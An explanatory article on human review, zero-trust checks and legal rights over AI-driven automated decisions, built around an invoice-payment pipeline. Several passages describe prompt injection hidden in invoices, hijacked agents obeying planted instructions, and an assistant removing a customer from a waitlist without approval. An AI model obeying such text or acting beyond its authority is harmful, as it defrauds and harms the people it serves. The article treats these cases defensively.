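# Human review and zero-trust validation of AI outputs in automated decisions

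## Automated decisions, human review and zero trust

Human review and zero-trust validation are two ways of stopping a wrong output from an artificial intelligence (AI) model before it does harm. In human review, a person examines the output before it takes effect and can stop or change it. Validation is an automatic check that an input or output meets stated rules before the next step uses it. Zero trust is the computer security principle that no user, device, program or message should be trusted by default, so the system checks each request. Zero-trust validation applies this principle to the AI model by treating every input and output as suspect until it passes a check.

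Organisations now let AI models approve payments, deny insurance claims, change records and adjust industrial equipment, sometimes without a person reviewing the output before it takes effect. A decision pipeline is software that takes in data, has a model produce an output and acts on that output. In some pipelines the model is part of an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools such as an email account or a payment interface. Many wrong outputs do little harm, but acting on a critical output could cause harm that is serious or hard to reverse. Organisations therefore need to decide which outputs a person should have to approve first, and how far automatic checks can replace that approval.

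### One invoice, from arrival to payment

Suppose a company receives an emailed invoice for $48,000 in the name of its packaging supplier. Software opens the attachment, extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the order number and the bank account, and passes the text to a model. The software may misread a digit, or the supplier may have billed the same delivery twice. A fraudster may have sent the invoice, using the supplier's name but a different bank account. The attachment may also contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model wrongly follows as an instruction, such as a line in white type telling it to mark the invoice as approved.

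The model can introduce its own errors when it compares the invoice with the order and recommends payment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that a language model may fill a gap in its knowledge with plausible but made-up information. Giving the model documents to work from does not fully prevent this, because it may still draw on its training, and the output often does not show where it has done so. A recommendation may therefore mention a confirmed delivery without any delivery record to support it.

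Ordinary software then checks the recommendation. It might confirm that the amount matches the purchase order, that the supplier is on the approved list and that the bank account is the one on file. These checks catch only the problems their author foresaw, and they depend on accurate records. If an attacker has already changed the account number on file, a payment to the attacker's account will pass the check.

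If the pipeline has an approval step, it halts until an authorised reviewer accepts or rejects the payment. The reviewer may see only the model's summary, or may accept the model's suggestion without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. After approval, the software instructs the bank to transfer the money. A fault at this stage can send the payment twice, and an attacker who has the agent's credentials may be able to call the bank's interface directly and skip every earlier check.

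The six agencies describe a hypothetical company in which several of these weaknesses combine. The company lets an agent handle procurement approvals, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges through it, so the attacker can modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a program with more privileges to act for them. The audit log helps little at first because it records each payment as a normal action by a trusted agent.

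### Approval, interruption and audit

People can oversee such a pipeline by approving an action before the software executes it, by watching the work as it runs and interrupting it, or by auditing the record afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend all three, and they pair the audit with "reversibility", without which people could not correct the errors an audit finds.

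Only approval before execution can prevent an act that nobody can undo. A supervisor with a stop button has almost no chance to stop the $48,000 invoice payment, because it is a single instruction that takes an instant to send. Interruption works better on a long task. If the pipeline is sending 900 payments and someone notices a fault after 40, stopping it prevents the other 860, though the first 40 have gone. Interruption also depends on a person keeping up, and the agencies caution that agent processes can outpace human monitoring. An audit may find the bad payment the next morning, and the company can then correct the rule that let it through and ask the bank to recover the money. Whether any money comes back depends on what the recipient has done with it.

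A minor incident from August 2026 followed the same pattern. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. A pause before the removal might have saved the other customer's place, which a complete log of the booking session would not have restored.

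Human approval works only if the pipeline sends the right actions to a reviewer. The six agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions those are. The approval step also has to fail closed, meaning that the action stops when a check fails or gives no answer. If a payment goes through because the request expired before the reviewer responded, the step offers no protection. The reviewer also has to reject the bad invoice when it appears, which no architecture can guarantee.

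### Where zero trust came from

Zero trust began as a criticism of how companies protected their networks. They usually put a strong barrier between the internet and the internal network, then trusted most of what was inside. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) trace this criticism to a US Department of Defense strategy called "black core", which moved security from the perimeter to individual transactions, and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against relying on a single static defence.

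The name "zero trust" came from John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester. ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) gives the generally accepted date as 2010, when he published his first report on the subject. Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* dates the concept to 2009 and sums it up as "Never trust, always verify".

*No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) compares the typical corporate network to a sweet with a hard shell and a soft middle. Its main example is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the large American credit bureaus and so had access to their clients' passwords. A criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings set up a laptop that downloaded the reports automatically, and the thefts went on for two years after he left the job in 2000. They involved about 30,000 identities and caused direct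 losses of at least $2.7 million. The credit bureaus never noticed, but one of their customers, Ford Motor Credit, found the scheme while reviewing its bills. The case is an argument against trusting insiders, and it also shows that an audit can uncover a theft but may not do so in time to prevent losses.

Kindervag proposed treating all network traffic as untrusted, whatever its source. He wanted security staff to secure access to every resource wherever it is, give each user only the access the job requires, and inspect and log all traffic. He reversed the slogan "trust but verify" into "verify and never trust" because he thought most of his profession trusted a great deal and verified very little. Forrester repeated the model in a 2013 submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2020 NIST published the document by Rose and colleagues as Special Publication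 800-207, a reference text for the field.

Four ideas carry the NIST version:

- A request from inside the company's own network gets no credit for its location and must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
- The system decides on each request separately, so permission to use one resource does not bring permission to use another.
- Each user or program receives least privilege, the smallest set of permissions that the task needs.
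- Defenders assume a breach, and design the system as if an attacker were already present.

Zero trust is less strict in practice than it sounds. Rose and colleagues define it in terms of decisions per request, but in their tenets they grant access per session, and they accept that the check may have happened "sometime recently" rather than immediately before the transaction. The time between check and transaction matters for a pipeline that moves money. The six agencies describe a hypothetical company whose customer-support agent keeps using cached permissions after an attacker has taken over one of its components, and they recommend a fresh decision for every request.

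### The decision point and the enforcement point

NIST divides checking between two components. The policy decision point decides whether to allow each request. The policy enforcement point, placed in front of the resource, applies the decision by opening, blocking or ending the connection. Within the decision point, a policy engine makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator sends the resulting commands to the enforcement point. According to NIST's draft guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), the decision can take into account the requester's identity and role, the health and credentials of the device, the sensitivity of the resource, the user's location, and whether the user's behaviour fits their past pattern.

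Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain zero trust. Everyone who passes the security checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area, and the checkpoint cannot control what happens there. Zero trust therefore puts the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects, to keep the trusted area behind it small.

In the invoice pipeline, the enforcement point belongs directly in front of the bank's payment interface. When the agent requests a transfer, the enforcement point holds the request while the decision point checks whether this agent may make this kind of payment at this time. The agent never holds a key that would let it bypass the enforcement point. This design also concentrates risk. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules can disrupt operations by mistake, and that an attacker who controls the policy administrator can allow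 access that should be denied. If the decision point goes offline, a system that fails closed stops all payments.

### From access requests to model outputs

These access controls check whether the request really comes from the procurement agent, whether the agent has permission to use the payment interface, and whether the server it runs on is in good order. All three checks can pass while the $48,000 goes to the wrong account, because none of them tests whether the content of the request is right.

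This gap existed before AI. Another of Kindervag's cases concerns Cynthia Whitehead, an employee with legitimate access to her company's payroll system. She reactivated the records of more than a dozen former staff, entered false statements that they were working for clients, and collected their wages, about $300,000 over three years. Her identity and access were genuine, but the data she entered was false. Forrester's *Developing a Framework to Improve Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), the submission to NIST, states more generally that network traffic cannot reveal whether a claimed identity is true, "let alone the intentions or incentives" of whoever sent it. Rose and colleagues concede that someone with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can reach, and that an attacker might trick a software agent into acting on the attacker's behalf.

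The problem becomes routine with AI agents, because an agent reads text from strangers all day and may obey it. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) study what they call the hijacked authorised agent on shared scientific supercomputers. An attacker plants instructions in a data file, the agent follows them, and authentication and authorisation both succeed because the agent has valid credentials and real permissions. Their system, AEGIS, therefore records what the agent does on the machine, compares this with a profile of permitted files, network addresses, tools and data volumes, and slows or shuts down an agent that strays outside it. In a small test against the researchers' own attacks, AEGIS detected all four kinds, with no false alarms on the harmless workflows they tried. The behavioural rules alone gave 75% detection, and the rest required signatures of known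 injection text. AEGIS also does not solve the invoice problem, because a payment made with a permitted tool to a permitted bank can stay within every limit and still be wrong.

Checking an output therefore takes different evidence from checking a cryptographic key, which either matches or does not. The claim that a company owes a supplier $48,000 has to agree with something outside the model, such as a purchase order, a delivery receipt or bank details that someone confirmed by telephone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise confirming the critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. This comparison is more useful if the data has provenance, a verifiable record of where it came from and what has changed it, because two sources that copy the same forged record will agree. Some outputs have no outside record to check against. Software can confirm that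 a letter refusing an insurance claim cites an existing clause of the policy, but deciding whether the clause fairly applies to a particular injury takes judgement. For such cases, a sensible pipeline needs a third option besides yes and no, called deferral, which passes the case from the model to a person.

The process must also include a point at which the check can happen. ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, reports advice from OWASP, a body that publishes guidance on software security, to separate recommending an action from executing it and to require approval for all sensitive actions. In the invoice pipeline, this means that the model can output "pay", but no money moves until another component acts on that output.

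### Five views and three disputes

People who accept this much still disagree about which control should carry the weight. Five views recur:

- Anyone whom an automated decision seriously affects should have a legal right to a decision by a human being, however accurate the model is.
- People should review only the riskiest outputs, so that their attention goes to actions that are costly or hard to undo.
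- Software should check every input, since a model cannot act on a forged document or hidden instruction that never reaches it.
- Software should check every output before execution, because a rule at that point applies whatever caused the error.
- A second model should review what the first one proposes, at a speed and volume that people cannot match.

An organisation can combine these controls, and the six agencies recommend versions of all of them except the legal right. They suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and add human approval for high-stakes ones. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, taken strictly, would rule out using an agent for the $48,000 payment. Companies that automate payments already go against that advice, so they still have to choose which controls to use.

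Much of the disagreement is factual. One dispute is whether reviewers notice errors. A right to a human decision and selective review both lose much of their value if the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer stops, is low. Another is whether review still works at high volume, since someone who reads twenty invoices a day with care may approve most of two thousand without checking them properly. Supporters of selective review would send reviewers fewer cases, while supporters of automatic checks and of a second model would handle most cases without people. The remaining dispute is whether automatic limits fixed in advance can replace a person when a decision cannot wait, such as cutting power to a machine that is about to fail.

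## The case for a legal right to a human decision

Supporters of a legal right to a human decision argue that when an organisation refuses someone a loan, a job or a medical treatment, it owes that person a decision-maker who can hear new facts, give reasons, depart from a rule that fits the case badly, and take responsibility for the result. A model can take in new facts only if somebody has built a way to submit them, and nobody can discipline or sue it for a bad decision.

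Credit scoring shows what supporters of this right object to. As the Court of Justice of the European Union described it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), an agency assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the group did. Suppose a woman has a low score because she missed three payments during a long hospital stay. The model may have no field for the hospital stay, however well it predicts on average. A loan officer can ask for the discharge letter, conclude that the missed payments are weak evidence of how she will behave in future, and approve the loan.

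The argument for a human decision still applies when a model is more accurate than people. If a model wrongly refuses one applicant in a hundred and loan officers wrongly refuse five, applicants as a group do better with the model, but the one it wrongly refuses still has nobody to appeal to. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary on the European rule by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, describes the principle as one of human dignity, meaning that a person should not become the "mere object" of a machine decision. But an officer who can depart from the rule for a good reason can also do so out of prejudice, and the four extra people whom the officers wrongly refuse might have preferred the model. Legislators have mostly compromised by allowing automated decisions under conditions and giving the person a way to reach a human being.

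### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, contains the best-known version of the right. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment with no human involvement. Although the article is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union reads it as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

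A company may still automate such a decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU requires any national law that authorises automated decisions to provide the same minimum safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin, need explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

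These exceptions make the right narrower than its name suggests. Where one applies, a human reviews the case only after the machine has decided, and usually only if the person affected asks. This review is an appeal, so it does not delay the action as an approval step would. An appeal can reverse a loan refusal, but a rejected job applicant may win one after the employer has hired somebody else.

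Article 22 also protects only human beings. If a model wrongly rejects the packaging supplier's $48,000 invoice, the supplier cannot invoke the article because it is a company. Neither can the customer if the model pays a fraudster. The article doesn't cover a wrong setting on an industrial machine either, unless the decision is about a person. Where it does apply, fines can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine against Uber.

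In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Its draft would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. The member states' governments then discussed a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, the compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The article still has the wording the EU adopted in 2016. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, an online copy of the law, lists that wording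 as in force, and Rijo still described the restriction as current law in October 2026.

### When a credit score is already the decision

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so a company might try to avoid it by putting an employee at the end of the process. The CJEU addressed a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved.

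A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. If that argument had succeeded, OQ would have had no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the lender generally would not have known how the score was calculated.

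The CJEU held that "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. As for the effect on OQ, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that produces the score is already making an automated decision. Article 22 then prohibits the scoring unless an exception applies and the safeguards are in place. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law supplied a valid exception, and that court had serious doubts.

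The ruling matters beyond credit. A software supplier that sells fraud or job-suitability scores may legally be making the decision, even if its customer employs someone to give final approval. The test depends on how the customer uses the score, which the supplier may be unable to observe. It also leaves many cases unclear. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly draws strongly on it, but the judgment gives no threshold for a bank that refuses seven in ten such applicants after its staff have read the files.

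### A right to an explanation

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot find out how the company reached it. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information that showed a very good credit standing and told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It claimed that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more.

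A Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. His list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have earned the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company had told her the truth.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to learn, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every calculation step would meet that standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The company could tell her, for instance, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of five months.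 The court also refused to accept a complicated model as an excuse for not explaining the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

If a company cannot explain to CK why she failed, its own human reviewer will also struggle to judge whether the refusal was right. The right can also work slowly. An Austrian court found against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019 in this case about a €10 phone contract, and more than five years later the parties were still disputing how to enforce the decision.

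### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The GDPR gives rights to the person affected. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 instead places duties on the companies that build and use AI systems. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The builder must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to that work must be able to:

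- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These provisions do not require a person to approve every output. A bank could comply by having trained staff monitor a scoring system and intervene when something looks wrong, without individually reviewing most applicants. An applicant who wants a person to reconsider the case still has to rely on the GDPR.

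Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. If a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a name on a list, the user may not act on the match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where legislators consider it disproportionate. The Act's preamble also makes the rule easier to meet, because it allows the system's operator to be one of the two people and suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to document the separate checks.

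Most of this does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk AI were due in August 2026 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and a year later for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a separate bill from the one on the GDPR, postponed both dates. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* puts the political deal on 7 May 2026 and the Parliament's vote on 16 June. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Until the duties apply, Article 22 remains the main general EU rule on human involvement in decisions about people.

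### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

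A British company can therefore automate most significant decisions without fitting them into one of the EU's three exceptions. The stricter approach now applies mainly to sensitive data. But the amended UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires the company to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

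The ICO distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and, if meaningful, takes the decision outside these rules. Intervention happens afterwards, when someone asks for a human to review the decision. The ICO's draft guidance in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls for a suitably qualified reviewer with the authority to change the result. The reviewer should see all the data the system used and consider any new evidence from the person affected. Random spot checks do not satisfy the duty, because the affected person must be able to start the review. The organisation must respond within a month, but can take two more if the request is complex.

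Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person's involvement counts if they can really influence the decision before it takes effect and have the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. People who design the scoring model do not meet this test, because they finish their work long before any particular applicant appears. A recruiter meets it by reading each candidate's score, answers and CV and then making the decision.

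None of this guidance is final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May 2026, that the regulator promised a final version that summer, and that a statutory code of practice is not expected to take effect until 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still called the guidance "forthcoming". The government can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying that certain kinds of human participation do or do not count as meaningful, so a future minister could make the test stricter or much easier to pass.

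### California's rules

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

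In California, a business must notify people before it uses automated decision-making technology on them, and in many cases they can opt out. A Californian may be able to refuse the automated process in advance, while the British rules let people challenge a decision after it is made. However, the business can often choose to replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

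The state went further for health insurance. Under SB 1120, passed in 2024, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether the treatment is necessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law also forbids a tool from basing its determination solely on data about groups of patients, a problem similar to the one OQ had with her credit score.

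In September 2026 California added a law on firing decisions that employers leave to AI alone. Any such law depends on how much a manager must do before a decision no longer counts as left to AI alone.

### What the reviewer must have

These laws agree more closely about the reviewer than about when a reviewer is necessary. The table sets out their requirements.

| Rule | Competence | Information | Authority | Time |
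|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not specified | Not specified | Must allow "human intervention" | Not specified |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Training, and an understanding of the system's limits | Ability to interpret the output | Can disregard, override, reverse or stop | No minimum per case |
| UK, ICO draft guidance | Suitable training and qualifications | All relevant data, plus new evidence | Can alter the decision | Reply normally due in a month; no minimum per case |
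| California privacy rules | Knows how to interpret the output | Output and other relevant information | Can make or change the decision | No minimum per case |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | Medical history, individual circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation | Makes the determination | No minimum per case |

The last column is the weakest because none of these laws sets a minimum time for each case. A reviewer can be qualified, have the full file and have full power to change the result, yet have only forty seconds per case. One could argue that a duty to consider the evidence implies enough time to read it, and a regulator would probably accept that in an extreme case, but this gives a manager no figure for planning next month's staffing.

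These requirements also set no minimum share of wrong outputs that the reviewer must catch. An organisation has to show that it appointed the right kind of person and gave that person the right powers, but not that the person stops wrong outputs. The requirements also don't specify whether the reviewer should form a view before seeing the model's recommendation. The order could matter a great deal for a doctor judging whether a patient needs surgery, since the recommendation may influence how the doctor reads the file.

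Several central terms also remain unsettled. "Similarly significant" effects clearly include a refused loan, but it is less clear whether they include a higher price or a worse work shift. The British guidance describes "meaningful" at length but gives no numerical standard. Some vagueness is reasonable, because a benefits appeal and a €10 phone contract do not need the same effort, but it means that organisations set the standard themselves until a regulator or court disagrees.

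### Review as a formality

Critics object that an organisation can satisfy a right to human review by paying someone to click "approve". Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, has criticised oversight laws in general on these grounds, and patients have accused health insurers of similar conduct in court. On this view the right can leave people worse off, because the organisation can point to a human signature without the review having helped the person affected.

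The regulator's evidence from British recruitment supports the objection. Most of the employers the ICO examined believed their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. In practice, managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of people near the bottom of the ranking. In the regulator's case study, a manager is trained to review every candidate but concentrates on those the tool marks green, and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button for each one. The law can therefore treat two applicants for the same job differently, because only the successful one had a human decision. In a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals cited in the same report, 37% said they automated rejections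 entirely.

Legislators have answered that a token review does not count as a review. The British regulator, the ICO, took this position before Parliament wrote it into law. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to check the system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it, and required them to have the "authority and competence" to go against it. The California rules write similar requirements into a definition, and the court in SCHUFA reached a related result by considering how much the score determines the outcome. An employer that relies on token reviews therefore gains no exemption. In the UK it has to provide the four safeguards, and in the EU it breaks the law unless one of the exceptions applies.

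This is a good answer to the legal objection, but it depends on someone detecting the rubber stamp. The database entry can look the same whether the reviewer thought for ten minutes or clicked after two seconds. According to the British draft guidance, organisations should record how the person reviewed the decision and monitor the results. The guidance suggests that the system may be faulty if reviewers often reverse challenged decisions. A low reversal rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model is accurate or that the reviewers have stopped checking.

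Employers also have an incentive to describe a weak review as a strong one, because an employer that can show meaningful human involvement escapes the special rules on automated decisions, including the duty to offer a human reconsideration. A rejected applicant who receives no explanation has little chance of proving that the review was weak. Article 86 of the AI Act reduces this problem for some high-risk systems by giving people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a human made the final decision.

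An employer with 3,000 applications can solve the problem by reading all of them properly, but it would lose much of the saving it bought the tool for. The British regulator accepts that automation exists to reduce human labour, and it lets employers choose between real human involvement in each decision and automated decisions with safeguards. Its expectations for AI agents suggest a similar compromise. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator, in an October 2026 call for evidence, listed human approval for high-risk actions among the emerging controls and asked for approval thresholds proportionate to the risk.

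## The case for reviewing only the riskiest outputs

Supporters of selective review point out that organisations have little time for careful checking. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take 21 full-time reviewers. If the company has only two, it can spend less than a minute on each invoice, or it can check about 96 properly and pay the rest without review. Supporters of selective review would check the 96 where a person is most likely to prevent a large loss.

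Choosing which outputs to review matters most when some errors would lose far more money than others. Suppose that 950 of the invoices are for $200 and 50 are for $20,000, that 1% of each group are wrong, and that reviewers stop 60% of the wrong ones. Reviewing the 50 large invoices takes about eight hours and prevents an expected loss of $6,000, or $720 an hour. Reviewing the 950 small ones takes almost 160 hours and prevents an expected loss of $1,140, or about $7 an hour.

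Supporters also claim that reviewing everything makes each review worse. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". AWS, which sells tools for building approval steps, offers no data for this claim, though separate research has examined how workload affects reviewers.

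### The Five Eyes guidance

Government security agencies have endorsed a version of selective review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published guidance on AI agents in May 2026. They are concerned about agents with excessive privileges, insecure designs or unexpected behaviour, about failures that spread between connected components, and about errors that nobody can trace to a cause.

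The agencies want organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. An agent should not carry out a high-impact action without prior human approval. The agencies list resetting a system, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network among the actions that need a checkpoint. A request to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person approves it.

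One hypothetical case shows why the type of action matters. A company gives an agent broad access to its computers to install software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and, while it is there, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A rule that sends every log deletion to a person for review would have stopped the deletion and let the patch through.

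The agent must not choose which actions need approval, because if it mistook a dangerous action for a routine one, it would also skip the review that might have caught the mistake. The agencies also want organisations to test regularly whether an agent can get around its human approvals. They want organisations to extend an agent's access in phases and withdraw some of it after failures.

If agents are used only for low-risk tasks, as the agencies advise, there seem to be no high-impact actions for anyone to approve. The agencies partly resolve this by asking for controls that stop an agent from moving from a low-risk task into riskier activities on its own. On that reading, the approval step keeps an agent within a safe task, and having one does not make it wise to give the agent dangerous work. The guidance gives no scale for impact, likelihood or reversibility, and no way to combine them,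 so a company must decide for itself whether a rare, irreversible error should rank above a common one that a clerk can fix.

AWS gives more specific tiers. An agent can read data without approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. These tiers do not help the invoice company much, because every payment is a financial transaction and all 1,000 would go to a reviewer. AWS does allow a reviewer to approve a narrow pattern once, such as a fixed monthly rent to a known account, so that later matching payments go through, but it advises against approving a whole type of operation this way. Most invoices do not fit such a pattern, so the company still needs a way to choose among actions of the same type.

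### When a review is worth its cost

A team can use a short calculation to choose which outputs to review. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss if the pipeline acts on it, and c the cost of a review. The reviewer catches a share d of wrong outputs and wrongly stops a share f of correct ones. Each wrongful stop costs F, perhaps in late fees or a supplier's goodwill.

Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, the company always pays c. It still loses L when the output is wrong and the reviewer misses the error, and it pays F when the reviewer stops a correct output. The expected cost is therefore:

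c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fF

Review pays when this is less than pL. Moving every term that contains p to one side gives the rule:

p > (c + fF) / (dL + fF)

Suppose a review costs $8, reviewers wrongly stop 5% of correct payments, and each wrongful stop costs $40. The table shows how likely an error must be before a review is worth its cost.

| Loss if wrong | Catch rate | Review pays when the chance of error is above |
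|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.6 | 3.3% |
| $5,000 | 0.6 | 0.33% |
| $5,000 | 0.2 | 1.0% |
| $48,000 | 0.6 | 0.035% |

Even a low error rate can justify reviewing large payments. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, a 0.5% error rate is enough to justify reviewing every $5,000 payment. If they catch only 20%, the same reviews cost more than they save. A low catch rate is therefore a reason to review fewer outputs and spend the money on better reviewers or other controls. Companies have to measure their reviewers' catch rate themselves.

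The formula includes all three factors in the Five Eyes guidance. Likelihood is p, and impact is L. Reversibility reduces L, because a company that usually recovers half of a mistaken payment loses half as much as one that recovers nothing.

The formula assumes that the company can buy another review for $8 whenever one is worthwhile. If its two reviewers can check only 96 invoices a day between them, the company should rank the invoices by the expected saving from review and check the top 96. The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed, although it may fall as the queue grows.

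### Chow's rule

Of these quantities, p is the hardest to know for a single case. Statisticians have studied a similar problem, called "classification with a reject option", in which a model may decline to answer. C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule as follows: the model should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer is greater than the loss from abstaining.

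*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a problem with two possible answers, in which the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error. If the question is whether an invoice is genuine, the model answers yes when the probability is above 0.8 and no when it is below 0.2. In between, it abstains and passes the invoice on. The exact probability is not needed, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

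Chow's rule is the review formula for a reviewer who catches every error and never stops a correct output. The threshold is then c/L, which is 0.16% for an $8 review and a $5,000 loss. With the imperfect reviewer in the table, the threshold is about twice as high.

The rule guarantees the lowest expected cost only if the system knows the true probability of each answer. Franc and his co-authors prove that two other goals lead to the same kind of rule. A company may want to automate as many cases as it can while keeping their average loss below a target, or to automate a fixed share at the lowest average loss. Either way, it should automate the cases with the lowest expected loss and send the rest to people. A manager can therefore start from the price of a review, an error target or a staffing limit.

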